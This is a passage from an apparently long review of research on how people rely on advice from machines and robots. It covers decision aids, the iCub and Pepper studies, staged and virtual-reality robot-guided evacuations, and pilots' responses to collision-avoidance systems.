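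People may come closer to simply obeying a machine when it has a better record. In *Automated decision aids* (2023), another study of aircraft conflicts, people treated an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an adviser. When the aid was right 95% of the time, they counted its recommendation itself as evidence, which moved them directly towards the recommended answer. People who were moved more in this way also trusted the aid more.

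Being busy doesn't necessarily have the same effect as time pressure. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged aircraft conflicts and, in some blocks of trials, also watched for particular call signs. The aid's direct influence on their decisions was weaker when they had this extra job. The researchers think this was a sensible adjustment, because answering too quickly would have made people miss the call signs.

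### Trust, listening time and experience

The worked example shows that people can rely more on advice when rushed without any change in trust or self-doubt. Two studies are consistent with this, though neither tested the model. Rosbach and colleagues found that a countdown moved pathologists closer to the AI's estimates but hardly changed their confidence, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. In Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues' *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (2025), 199 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from animated human faces. They followed trustworthy-looking faces no more than untrustworthy-looking ones. They also decided faster when they agreed with the advice, as they would if it gave the advised answer a head start. But the advice was usually right, so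 agreement often coincided with good evidence, which could also explain the faster decisions.

The model assumes that taking in advice takes no time, but a searcher has to read it or listen to it. Suppose hearing the robot takes half a second, and she must still finish in 1.56 seconds on average, as she would alone. A head start of 0.3 saves some time, but she still has to narrow her thresholds from 1.5 to about 1.26. With a robot that is right 80% of the time, she is then wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 8% without the robot. She could do better by giving such an accurate robot a larger head start, but a searcher who listens to advice and barely uses it may do worse than one who never hears it.

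The model also keeps the head start fixed, although people learn from a robot's mistakes. If a few errors halved the searcher's head start to 0.15, wrong advice would mislead her at 40% of forks instead of 55% when she is hurried. In the aircraft experiment by Strickland and colleagues, the aid influenced people less in the second session than in the first, though still substantially. They learned the right answer after every mistake. A searcher who never finds out which corridor was right lacks that reason to adjust her head start, even if the robot often misleads her.

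## How closely does reliance follow the robot's reliability?

People usually rely more on a machine that is right more often, provided they find out whether its advice was right. Without that feedback, they can follow an unreliable machine as readily as a reliable one. Even with feedback, they are slow to notice a small decline in reliability, and they may rate a robot lower for faults that have little to do with its advice.

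### A robot that looks at the answer

The best evidence from a physical robot comes from *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026). In its first experiment, 49 people sat opposite the humanoid robot iCub and sorted blue and yellow cubes. In each of 120 trials, a screen between them showed two bars, each a mixture of blue and yellow. The participant had to put her cube in the container beside the bar with more of the cube's colour. Before she could move, iCub turned its head and eyes towards one of the containers. The bars had been visible for about five seconds by then, and she had no deadline for answering. Afterwards she learned whether she was right, and won or lost two points.

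For 25 participants, iCub looked at the right container half the time, which is no better than chance. For the other 24, it did so 80% of the time. The bars differed by 5 or 8 percentage points on easy trials and by 1 or 4 on hard ones.

| Robot's gaze | Trials | Errors when the robot was right | Errors when the robot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | Easy | 4% | 5% |
| Right 50% of the time | Hard | 20% | 22% |
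| Right 80% of the time | Easy | 3% | 4% |
| Right 80% of the time | Hard | 16% | 31% |

The robot's gaze made a statistically significant difference only in the last row. People used its gaze when the robot was reliable and they had trouble seeing the answer themselves.

The errors in that row are good evidence of reliance, since following the robot when it was wrong could only hurt participants. Their success when it was right doesn't show that they used its gaze, because they could have reached the same answer with their own eyes. Any distraction from a misleading head turn should have hurt both groups, who saw the same movements and equally difficult bars. Yet only the group with the reliable robot made many more errors.

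Perez-Osorio and colleagues say that participants strongly relied on the robot, but the effect looks modest. Suppose a participant copied the robot on some hard trials and judged for herself on the rest. Copying would add errors only when the robot was wrong, so the share of trials she copied would equal the gap between the error rates when the robot was wrong and when it was right, or 15%. If the robot was right on 80% of the hard trials, the group's overall error rate on these was 19%, compared with 21% in the group with the useless robot. Copying the robot every time would have given 20%.

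These averages cover the whole session, so they don't show how soon the two groups began to differ. The easy trials probably helped people judge how reliable the robot was, because people were right on about 96% of them and could often have seen that the robot was wrong before the feedback confirmed it.

A second experiment suggests that a robot's reliability isn't the only thing that influences people. A recorded voice mentioned, for example, something to drink, and iCub looked at a bottle of juice or a bottle of fabric softener. A letter then flashed beneath one of the bottles, and 39 people had to identify it within about 1.3 seconds. Only half the time did the letter appear beneath the bottle iCub was looking at. People still identified it faster when it appeared there, but only if that bottle matched what the voice had mentioned. Plausible behaviour can apparently attract attention even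 when it predicts nothing, though the experiment didn't test whether people took advice.

### When the task is hard for the robot too

Huang, Rau and Ma (2021), in *Will you listen to a robot?*, had people pick the longest of eight lines with advice from robots of high or low ability. People trusted the high-ability robots more and felt more confident with their advice. They trusted the robots less when the task was complex or the risk was high. When the task was complex, they were also less confident and less inclined to change their decisions.

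The difference from the iCub result may depend on whether people expected the task to be hard for the robot too. iCub's gaze was equally accurate on easy and hard trials, and participants could learn this from the feedback. People comparing eight lines may have assumed that a task they found difficult would also be difficult for the robot. That assumption would be reasonable if both were looking at the same lines, but less so if a searcher couldn't see through smoke and the robot had a heat sensor.

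### One good partner and one bad one

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested whether people could keep track of two on-screen AI partners at once. Their 80 participants, nearly all serving in the military, had to learn a pattern and predict whether the next number would be 1, 2 or 3. They chose, saw a partner's advice and chose again. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the researchers described both as about 90% reliable. The partners alternated every ten trials, across 40 practice trials and 100 real ones.

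When participants disagreed with their partner, they followed the better partner clearly more often than the worse one, so they had not simply accepted the description. The difference in accuracy was large enough to notice quickly, since in 20 practice trials the better partner would be right about 18 times and the worse one about 12.

Participants followed the worse partner in 51% to 60% of disagreements, depending on the condition. McGuire and Bernkopf treat this as a good match for its 60% reliability, but reliance should depend on who is more likely to be right when the two disagree, rather than match overall reliability. Participants disagreed with their partners on 56% of trials. If errors were independent and wrong answers evenly spread, this suggests that participants' first choices were right only about half the time. The worse partner would then have been right in about 50% of disagreements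 and the participant in 33%, with both wrong in the rest. Participants should therefore have followed even this partner unless they had good reason to be sure of their own choice. They could tell the partners apart, but they probably relied on the worse one too little.

Before the main task, half the participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a 15-minute procedure in which people feel judged and have little control. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, and reported anxiety both rose. There was no time pressure, so the experiment tested stress separately from haste. Stress had no overall effect on reliance, although stressed participants reported more trust in both partners.

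The results looked different among the 63 men. Among those who didn't know that correct answers earned money, stressed men relied on the better partner less than unstressed men did. Stressed men who knew about the money followed the better partner 27 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with 10 points for stressed men who didn't know. Stress may therefore make people worse at telling good advisers from bad ones when they have little incentive to pay attention. But the men were split into four small groups, and those who knew about the money also saw their earnings on the screen throughout, which may have made it easier to track each partner's performance.

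### Advice without feedback

People can be bad at judging an adviser if no one tells them the right answers. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an on-screen AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others.

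With feedback after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The researchers found that a good record no longer made an assistant more persuasive, so the unhelpful one's higher figure is not good evidence of a real advantage.

Feedback was probably especially important in this task because most people couldn't use their own knowledge to check the assistant, and the assistant could always produce an argument. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the two-choice questions right. However, Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people sometimes adjusted to human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were.

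Feedback worked quickly here because people only had to tell an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong, and four conversations were enough for that. People tended to rely on any assistant from the start, rather than gradually coming to rely on the helpful one. They reduced their reliance only when they saw an assistant make mistakes. A searcher who behaved the same way would follow her robot at first and learn to ignore it only if it misled her.

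### False alarms and misses

A robot that warns of danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. In principle, a searcher's response to an alarm should depend only on how often the alarms are right, and her response to silence only on how often silence is right. But in earlier experiments reviewed by Wiczorek and colleagues, false alarms made people less willing to act on alarms and to trust silence, while misses affected only their trust in silence.

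Their own experiment with red "threat" and green "no threat" cues produced a similar pattern. Students ignored a green cue that was right 90% of the time if their red cue was right only 75% of the time, but relied on it if their red cue was right 95% of the time. In two other groups, people followed a 90% accurate red cue about equally whether the green one was right 75% or 95% of the time. Each group had about 15 students, however, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

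One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice, since a device that misses something often stays silent. That can't be the full explanation, because these students saw a cue before every image and got feedback after every answer. They may still have paid closer attention to the red cues, or they may have been more afraid of missing a threat, so any sign of unreliability made them check the images themselves. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) still describe the cause as unclear in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*.

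Ignoring the cues hurt students' performance. Those with the more reliable systems eventually performed at a level equivalent to about 88% accuracy, but the cues alone were right about 92% of the time.

Outside the laboratory, the searcher's own choices affect which of the robot's errors she discovers. If she turns back at an alarm, she may never learn whether the corridor was safe. If she walks on because the robot is silent, she will find any danger it missed. She could therefore learn about most of its misses but few of its false alarms, and keep obeying a robot that raises far too many false alarms. Consistent with this, Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, cites research finding that people were insensitive to a system's reliability when they had neither a description of it nor feedback, especially if the system raised false alarms but never missed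 anything.

### A slow, unannounced decline

A robot may also become less reliable during a mission, perhaps because soot builds up on its sensor. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large such a decline must be before people notice. Sixty people checked an on-screen aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. They first learned its normal reliability, 75% or 90%, over at least 60 trials. During the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants pressed a button as soon as they thought it had declined. The researchers report no time limit.

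When an aid began at 90% reliability, its reliability had to fall by 9.7 points for participants to have an even chance of reporting the loss after 40 trials, and by 4.6 points after 100. For an aid that began at 75%, the figures were 10.1 and 2.5 points. The estimates for 20 trials were 16 points from 90% and 18 points from 75%, but these are extrapolations, since the largest loss in the experiment was 10 points.

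The researchers' statistical model also gives the chance that a typical participant has reported a decline by a given trial:

| Initial reliability | Trials so far | No decline | 5-point decline | 10-point decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 75% | 60 | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 75% | 100 | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 90% | 60 | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 90% | 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% |

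People who began with the 75% aid had a lower threshold after 100 trials, which makes them look more sensitive to small declines. But they also reported many declines that had not happened, so the lower threshold is partly due to a greater readiness to press the button.

Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability leads people to dismiss early errors as bad luck. This is plausible, but the number of errors might produce the same pattern without any complacency. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, while one that is right 75% of the time makes about 25, so people have many more occasions to suspect a decline that isn't there. A 10-point loss in reliability doubles the first aid's errors but raises the second's by only 40%, which could explain why large losses stood out more clearly when the aid was more reliable at first.

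Slow detection is also partly unavoidable. If an aid is equally likely to have an accuracy of 90% or 80%, an ideal observer who knows this will identify the correct figure about 74% of the time after 20 trials and 92% of the time after 100. Someone who reports nothing after 20 trials may be waiting for better evidence, which participants in this experiment could do without much loss.

Failing to notice a small decline in the robot's reliability does little harm if the robot is still more accurate than the person. A searcher who is right at 70% of forks on her own should keep following a robot whose reliability falls from 90% to 80%, at least when she has no special reason to be confident in her own choice. If its reliability falls from 75% to 65%, she should return to her own judgement, but she would probably pass dozens of forks before she noticed the decline.

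People may notice a problem with a robot and still follow its advice. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people respond when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. They most often supposed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation when they suspected that it had malfunctioned. This tendency matters even more when a robot makes an error before a fire.

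### When Pepper interrupts

A robot can also make mistakes that are unrelated to the right answer. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied conversational blunders by Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, nodded and gestured, and half met one that stayed still.

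The men had three sessions, each beginning with four minutes of small talk. They then imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three survival items. Pepper then argued for an item they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could revise the ranking. Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked people to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

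Pepper's influence score, which reflects how often people changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after Pepper made errors, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Participants' reported trust also fell. The errors always came last, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the drop, but Topoglu and colleagues report small effects in the same direction when they varied the order.

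It is less clear that an expressive robot loses more influence than a motionless one. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. But the researchers' own paper, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors reduced trust and influence for both robots, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded. Activity rose in regions involved in social reasoning only when the expressive robot erred. People's trust also predicted whether they took the expressive robot's advice, but not the motionless one's. These links came from exploratory analyses of 25 men in each group, so they need to be replicated.

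### Are blunders evidence of bad advice?

Whether the men were right to discount Pepper's advice depends on the kind of blunder. A robot may interrupt because it has poor speech recognition, which is little reason to doubt its heat sensor. An illogical argument is a better reason to doubt its advice, especially when the robot has nothing else to offer. There is no correct ranking of five paintings, so Pepper could only give people good or bad reasons to change their minds. Because Pepper made both kinds of blunder in the same session, the experiment can't show which kind reduced its influence or how well people track a robot's accuracy.

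The odds rule can help the earlier searcher, whose new robot is equally likely to be a poor model (right 60% of the time) or a good one (95%). If poor models interrupt one and a half times as often as good ones, an interruption raises the chance that her robot is poor from 50% to 60%. The robot's expected accuracy falls from 77.5% to 74%, so a searcher who is right 70% of the time should still prefer its answer. If poor models give illogical reasons four times as often as good ones, hearing one raises the chance that her robot is poor from 50% to 80%. Its expected accuracy is then 67%, so she should prefer her own answer. If good and poor models interrupt equally often, she should ignore the interruption.

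People don't always treat a robot's mistakes as signs of incompetence. In an experiment described in the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), people noticed a robot's mistakes but did not rate it as significantly less intelligent than one that made none, and they liked it more. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some failures hurt a robot's perceived reliability more than others, but that a later success removed these differences.

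First impressions may last longer when people know a robot over several days. Topoglu's dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (2026), includes a four-day experiment in which people who began with a faulty robot reported more rapport once they switched to a good one. But rapport is different from reliance, and searchers rarely have four days to get to know a robot.

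### Learning on a short mission

To track a robot's reliability, a searcher needs feedback on whether its advice was right, enough cases to tell skill from luck, and time to check. A short mission may provide none of these.

Suppose her robot is right either 60% or 90% of the time, like the two partners in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment, and both are equally likely. If she learns whether five pieces of advice were right and draws the best possible conclusion, she will correctly identify which kind of robot she has about 79% of the time. With 20 outcomes, that rises to about 95%. But on a mission with 20 forks, she may learn only five outcomes, because she never sees what was down most of the corridors she passed.

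Checking the robot's advice would give a searcher more evidence about its reliability, but it takes time. Tan's participants checked every output of their aid, and Perez-Osorio's had about five seconds to study the bars before the robot gave its hint. A searcher who follows the robot without checking, to save time, misses evidence that could have shown her it was wrong, and she reaches the next fork knowing little more about the robot.

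## Do people follow faulty robots in an emergency?

In staged emergencies, many people follow a robot they have just seen make mistakes. In the best-known experiment, everyone who faced the choice followed the robot, although its advice may have looked sensible at the time. A recent virtual-reality study is stronger evidence of overreliance, because more than half of the people a robot guided towards danger followed it.

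### A staged office fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a physical robot out of a smoky building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. The participants, mostly students, did not know that it would involve an emergency. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. It guided half of them efficiently, but with the other half it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. In the conference room, the participants filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

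While the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. A participant who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. She could instead leave through the doorway she had entered, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, although the researchers had expected people to stop following one that had guided them badly a few minutes earlier. There were 13 participants in each group, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers.

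According to Ubergizmo (2016), thirty people took part, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two never left the conference room. If those who stayed are counted as not following the robot, 26 of 28 people followed it, or 93%. Motherboard reported that 26 of 30 chose to follow, which suggests that four refused. Computerworld incorrectly reported that all 26 had seen the robot enter the wrong room, when only half had.

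With 13 people in each group, the experiment can rule out a large effect of the robot's earlier mistakes but not a modest one. If those mistakes had cut the share of people willing to follow the robot to 80%, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. At 90%, the chance would have been about 25%.

### A broken robot and a dark room

The researchers tested three other kinds of failure on 16 more people. Ten of them, in two groups of five, met a robot that had broken down or could not move. With several people, the robot stopped and an experimenter told them it was broken. The other six found the robot pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Daily Dot reports that two of the six went into the room and two stayed beside the robot.

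R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's totals for all 42 people: 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. The results for each kind of failure follow by subtraction:

| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited with it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided them well beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
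| Went to the wrong room beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down or could not move | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a blocked, dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only an obvious mistake during the emergency itself made many people stop following the robot. In the dark-room group, four of six people did not follow it, compared with none of the 26 in the main experiment. The group was tiny, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because if the dark room had no effect, all four refusals would have fallen in this group only about once in 2,400 times. However, the researchers ran the test as an exploratory follow-up, so something else may have differed between the groups.

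People can recognize bad advice more easily when the robot makes a mistake during the emergency than when it made one earlier. If the robot directs them to a blocked doorway, they can see that the advice is bad. But if they watched it enter the wrong room before the emergency, they have to remember this, infer that the robot may not know the exits, and act on that conclusion in the smoke.

People who saw that the advice was bad didn't always go to a better exit. The two who waited with the robot didn't follow its advice, but they didn't choose an exit themselves either. Waiting like this could be fatal in a real fire, and a switch rate wouldn't record it.

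### Was it a mistake to follow?

Robinette and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust. The term fits anyone who climbed past furniture into a dark room, but it fits the 26 people in the main experiment less clearly. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, and the robot was directing them to another exit, which could be good advice in a real fire.

Smoke can make it reasonable to follow a robot that has already made a mistake. Suppose that exactly one of two exits is safe and that a robot which has already got lost once is still right 70% of the time. On an ordinary day, a visitor might be 95% sure that the door she came in by is safe. If the robot points to the other exit, Bayes' rule puts the odds that the robot is right at 70/30 × 5/95, a probability of about 11%, so she should ignore it. If smoke in the hallway makes her only 60% sure of her door, the odds rise to 70/30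 × 40/60, a probability of about 61%, and she should follow the robot.

These percentages are invented, and someone who thought the robot no better than chance should still have taken the familiar door. The experiment shows that people will follow a robot soon after it has guided them badly, when its new advice is plausible. It can't show that following was unreasonable, because it didn't measure what people believed about either exit.

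People may also not have realised how easily they could leave another way. According to Wagner's slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. But they knew the way they had come in, and the slides cite evidence that evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered. The robot therefore probably changed where people went, but the experiment can't measure by how much because it had no group without a robot.

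The robot's official role may explain part of its influence. Motherboard reports that several participants cited its emergency label as a reason for trusting it. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. An experimenter could test this by removing the label, or by having a person in a fire warden's vest give the same directions. If people followed the warden just as readily, the robot's influence would have more to do with its official role than with its being a robot.

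Official guidance can also be wrong. Wagner (2021) recalls in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told evacuees to return to their desks. A robot with an out-of-date map could similarly lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

### Did people think they were in danger?

Participants in an experiment may assume that the researchers will keep them safe. They may also treat following the robot as part of the task, especially if they have already followed it to a conference room. Wagner's slides report low realism scores for the 2016 experiment and a noticeable change in how confused people said they were. Some participants probably suspected that the fire was staged.

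A field study by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner's slides summarise, avoids part of this problem. A robot asked students who had recently received a security warning to let it into a secure building. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been counting on an experimenter to protect them. When the robot had an excuse for going in, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. However, they were granting a robot's request with no alarm sounding, and someone who considers the possibility of a bomb may think it very unlikely.

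The role of urgency is also uncertain. Georgia Tech Research Institute contrasts the smoke experiment with earlier simulations, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner's slides show that the simulated office evacuation included an emergency, which people saw on a screen, although Computerworld describes the earlier experiments as having the emergency removed. The difference in results could come from the physical smoke, the physical robot or meeting an experimenter in person.

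None of this evidence isolates the effect of time pressure. The 2016 experiment had an alarm but no stated deadline, and no comparison group had more time to choose. It can show what people do when smoke appears suddenly, but not whether they would have followed the robot less often with more time to think.

### A crowd running the other way

The 2016 participants chose between a robot and their own knowledge of the building. In a real evacuation, they would usually see other people too. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow a robot or groups running towards a different exit, and most followed the groups.

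How a robot guides people also affects whether they follow it. Wagner's 2021 paper describes a virtual experiment in which one robot led some participants all the way to the exit, while others met a series of stationary robots, each pointing to the next. Significantly more people followed the single robot. The paper also cites another group's test, in which a physical robot shortened a simulated evacuation although only about 12% of evacuees followed it. The fact that everyone followed a robot in one smoky office is therefore a poor predictor of what a robot would achieve in a crowded building.

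Following a crowd can be sensible, since even two people who judge independently may together provide better evidence than a robot that is more accurate than either of them. But people running together have often copied one another. If nineteen people are following the first runner, the group may know no more than that runner. In that case, the robot's advice deserves more weight than the group's.

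People could die if they rely too little on a robot. Wagner's slides cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of the danger when a crowd meets a choke point. A robot that directed people to a less crowded exit would help only if they were willing to leave the crowd.

### Into a virtual fire

A virtual-reality study led by Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis at the University of California, Merced, and published in late 2026, exposed people to much clearer danger. The sample was 298 students, according to *За роботом хоть в огонь*, a Russian news report in Подмосковье сегодня. A robot accompanied them through a virtual building, lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire broke out or a shooting began.

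홍's *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (2026), a Korean news report, describes how the researchers staged the emergencies. They recreated their own laboratory in the virtual world, down to a red stapler on a desk. In the simulated fire, a device around the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the simulated shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it.

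Of the people who received dangerous directions, 59% followed the robot past a safe exit or hiding place, towards flames or gunfire. When the robot switched off, everyone fled to safety or hid.

That last result deals with two of the objections to the 2016 experiment, because people evidently could find somewhere safe without help and took the emergency seriously. It also provides the missing baseline. If nobody goes towards the danger when the robot is off and 59% go when it leads them there, the robot accounts for all of the 59%, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

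The virtual-reality experiment doesn't settle whether participants expected the researchers to protect them, because people in a headset know that virtual flames can't burn them. Someone might run from the fire when alone because that is the obvious thing to do in the scene, and follow the robot when it is there because that seems to be the point of the exercise.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022), an earlier description of the set-up, includes a step meant to keep participants from assuming that they had to follow the robot. The team planned a calm visit to another building before the emergency. There the robot would explain that people could leave by any exit, then ask the participant to lead the way out by whichever one she liked. If the final study kept this step, participants had already practised leaving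 without being led, so they had less reason to think that they had to follow.

It was also easier to tell that the advice was bad than in 2016. A visitor who sees a marked exit and is 95% sure that it is safe should not walk towards a fire because a robot that has already got lost twice tells her to. A visitor who follows the robot might still be making a mistake of attention rather than judgement, since she may be watching the robot and never look at the exit. Wagner and colleagues planned to record eye movements, which could distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

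The two experiments differed in too many ways for the fall from 100% to 59% to be evidence that visible danger or an admission of error makes people more careful. They also can't show how much the robot's mistakes mattered in the virtual building. If the robot got lost with everyone, as the news reports suggest, there was no comparison group with a competent guide.

Admitting a mistake may have helped the robot regain participants' trust. The researchers meant the errors to show that the robot was fallible, but according to Wagner's slides, apologies and promises could restore trust in a robot during a simulated evacuation, depending on when it made them. Participants may have taken "I took a wrong turn" as a warning, or as a sign that the robot could detect when it was lost.

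### Why the humanlike robot drew more followers

The robot's appearance made a large difference. Both news reports say 69% followed the humanlike robot. For the other type, the Korean report gives 49% and the Russian one gives 46–49%. If 150 of the 298 students received dangerous directions and half of them had the humanlike robot, the 95% confidence interval for a 20-point gap would run from about 5 to 35 points.

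This effect is larger than the one Holbrook's team found in the online threat-identification task, where a humanoid shape hardly changed how often people switched. According to the Russian report, the humanlike robot also gestured actively. An arm waving towards a corridor is easier to understand in smoke than a box on wheels, whatever people think of the robot, so the robot's movements may have mattered as much as its shape.

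The two tasks also differed in which attitudes toward the robot were linked to following it. In the threat-identification task, people who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often. In the virtual emergency, according to the Russian report, following the robot was linked more to liking it than to rating it as intelligent. The Korean report describes this as liking robots in general. The difference matters because people could have come to like this robot as a result of following it, but following it could not have caused an attitude they already held.

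The two tasks may involve different motives. Deciding which symbol a photograph carried is a question of fact, so it makes sense to ask who is better at it. In an emergency, people may simply want company. The researchers suggest that severe stress narrows attention and strengthens the urge to depend on others, which becomes dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. That is plausible, but testing it would require having the same robot give the same bad directions when there is no emergency.

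A robot can also cause harm by keeping people where they are. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook describes another study by the laboratory in which over half the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. This kind of bad advice could be easier to follow, because staying requires no action and may feel safer than walking towards flames.

### How well does virtual reality stand in for a building?

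Staging a physical emergency is slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), for example, had 14 participants. Virtual reality allows larger samples and more frightening scenes, but it helps only if people behave in it as they would in a real building.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this by repeating the researchers' earlier robot-guided evacuation of a real building in a virtual copy of it. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In both settings, people followed a robot to a location and were reading an article when a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of closer ones they knew.

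People's choice of exit, the time they took to leave and their trust in the robot were all similar in the two settings. This is good evidence that virtual reality can replace a staged evacuation of that kind. The evidence applies less to the 2026 study, because nobody can compare a virtual shooting with a physical one, and an alarm that goes off while people are reading is much milder than flames or gunfire.

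It also doesn't show that either setting matches a real fire. People in a building and people in a headset could behave alike because both suspect that the alarm is part of the experiment, and both could act differently if they believed they might die. Wagner's 2021 paper warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies, and argues for experiments with real robots in realistic conditions, though even these wouldn't put people in danger.

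### Pilots with seconds to respond

Airline pilots, by contrast, train to obey a machine in an actual emergency. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one comes dangerously close. Pilots should normally begin responding within about five seconds. The system is a cockpit instrument rather than a robot, but its advice is urgent and the pilots still control the plane.

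Pilots don't always follow their collision-avoidance systems. In July 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane approached each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the airliner's crew to descend. Moments later, their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, but they kept descending, as the controller had instructed. The cargo plane's crew also descended, as their own system had told them to. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on both planes.

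The accident shows why training alone may not be enough to make pilots follow these instructions, though one case can't establish how often they disregard them. The airliner's crew had only seconds to choose between the controller and the collision-avoidance system, whereas people in the staged fires usually had instructions from just one source. Pilots must now follow the system over the controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so they don't have to weigh the two on the spot.

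A pilot may also fail to comply because she sees an aircraft through the window and judges that it will pass safely, perhaps without realising that the warning is about a different one. Or she may respond in the right direction but too late or too gently, which a simple count of who complied would miss.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from experience. Suppose only one in a thousand instructions from a collision-avoidance system is needed to prevent a collision. A pilot could ignore every instruction of her career without harm and conclude that the system is overcautious. Following the instructions would still be right, because an unnecessary climb is far less harmful than a collision.

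The pilot's choice also affects the other crew, because the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A pilot who goes against her system's advice may steer into the path of a crew following theirs, as happened over Überlingen. An evacuee who ignores a robot mostly risks her own life, whereas a pilot who ignores this system also takes away protection from everyone on the other plane.

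## Does the joint decision beat the better of the two alone?

On average, people do better with a machine's help than alone, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. When a pilot's collision-avoidance system and the controller disagree, the pilot follows the system, under a rule set in advance. A searcher working with a robot also needs a rule for combining her judgment and the robot's advice into one choice, including what to do if time runs out.

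### Ways to form the final choice

In most experiments, a person decides with advice from a machine. If she hasn't chosen by the deadline, nothing happens unless the designers have set a default. In their luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues counted an unfinished search as "safe", which would be a dangerous default at an airport.

A team can instead average the searcher's and the robot's estimates of a quantity, such as the distance to a trapped person. If the searcher gives no estimate in time, the team can use the robot's alone. When the choice is between two corridors, the team can average the probabilities that the searcher and the robot assign to each one.

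Simple averaging works best when the two parties are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the average beats the better party's estimate only when the other party's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better party's. Zonca's participants made errors twice as large as their partner's, so a simple average would have been less accurate than the partner's estimate alone.

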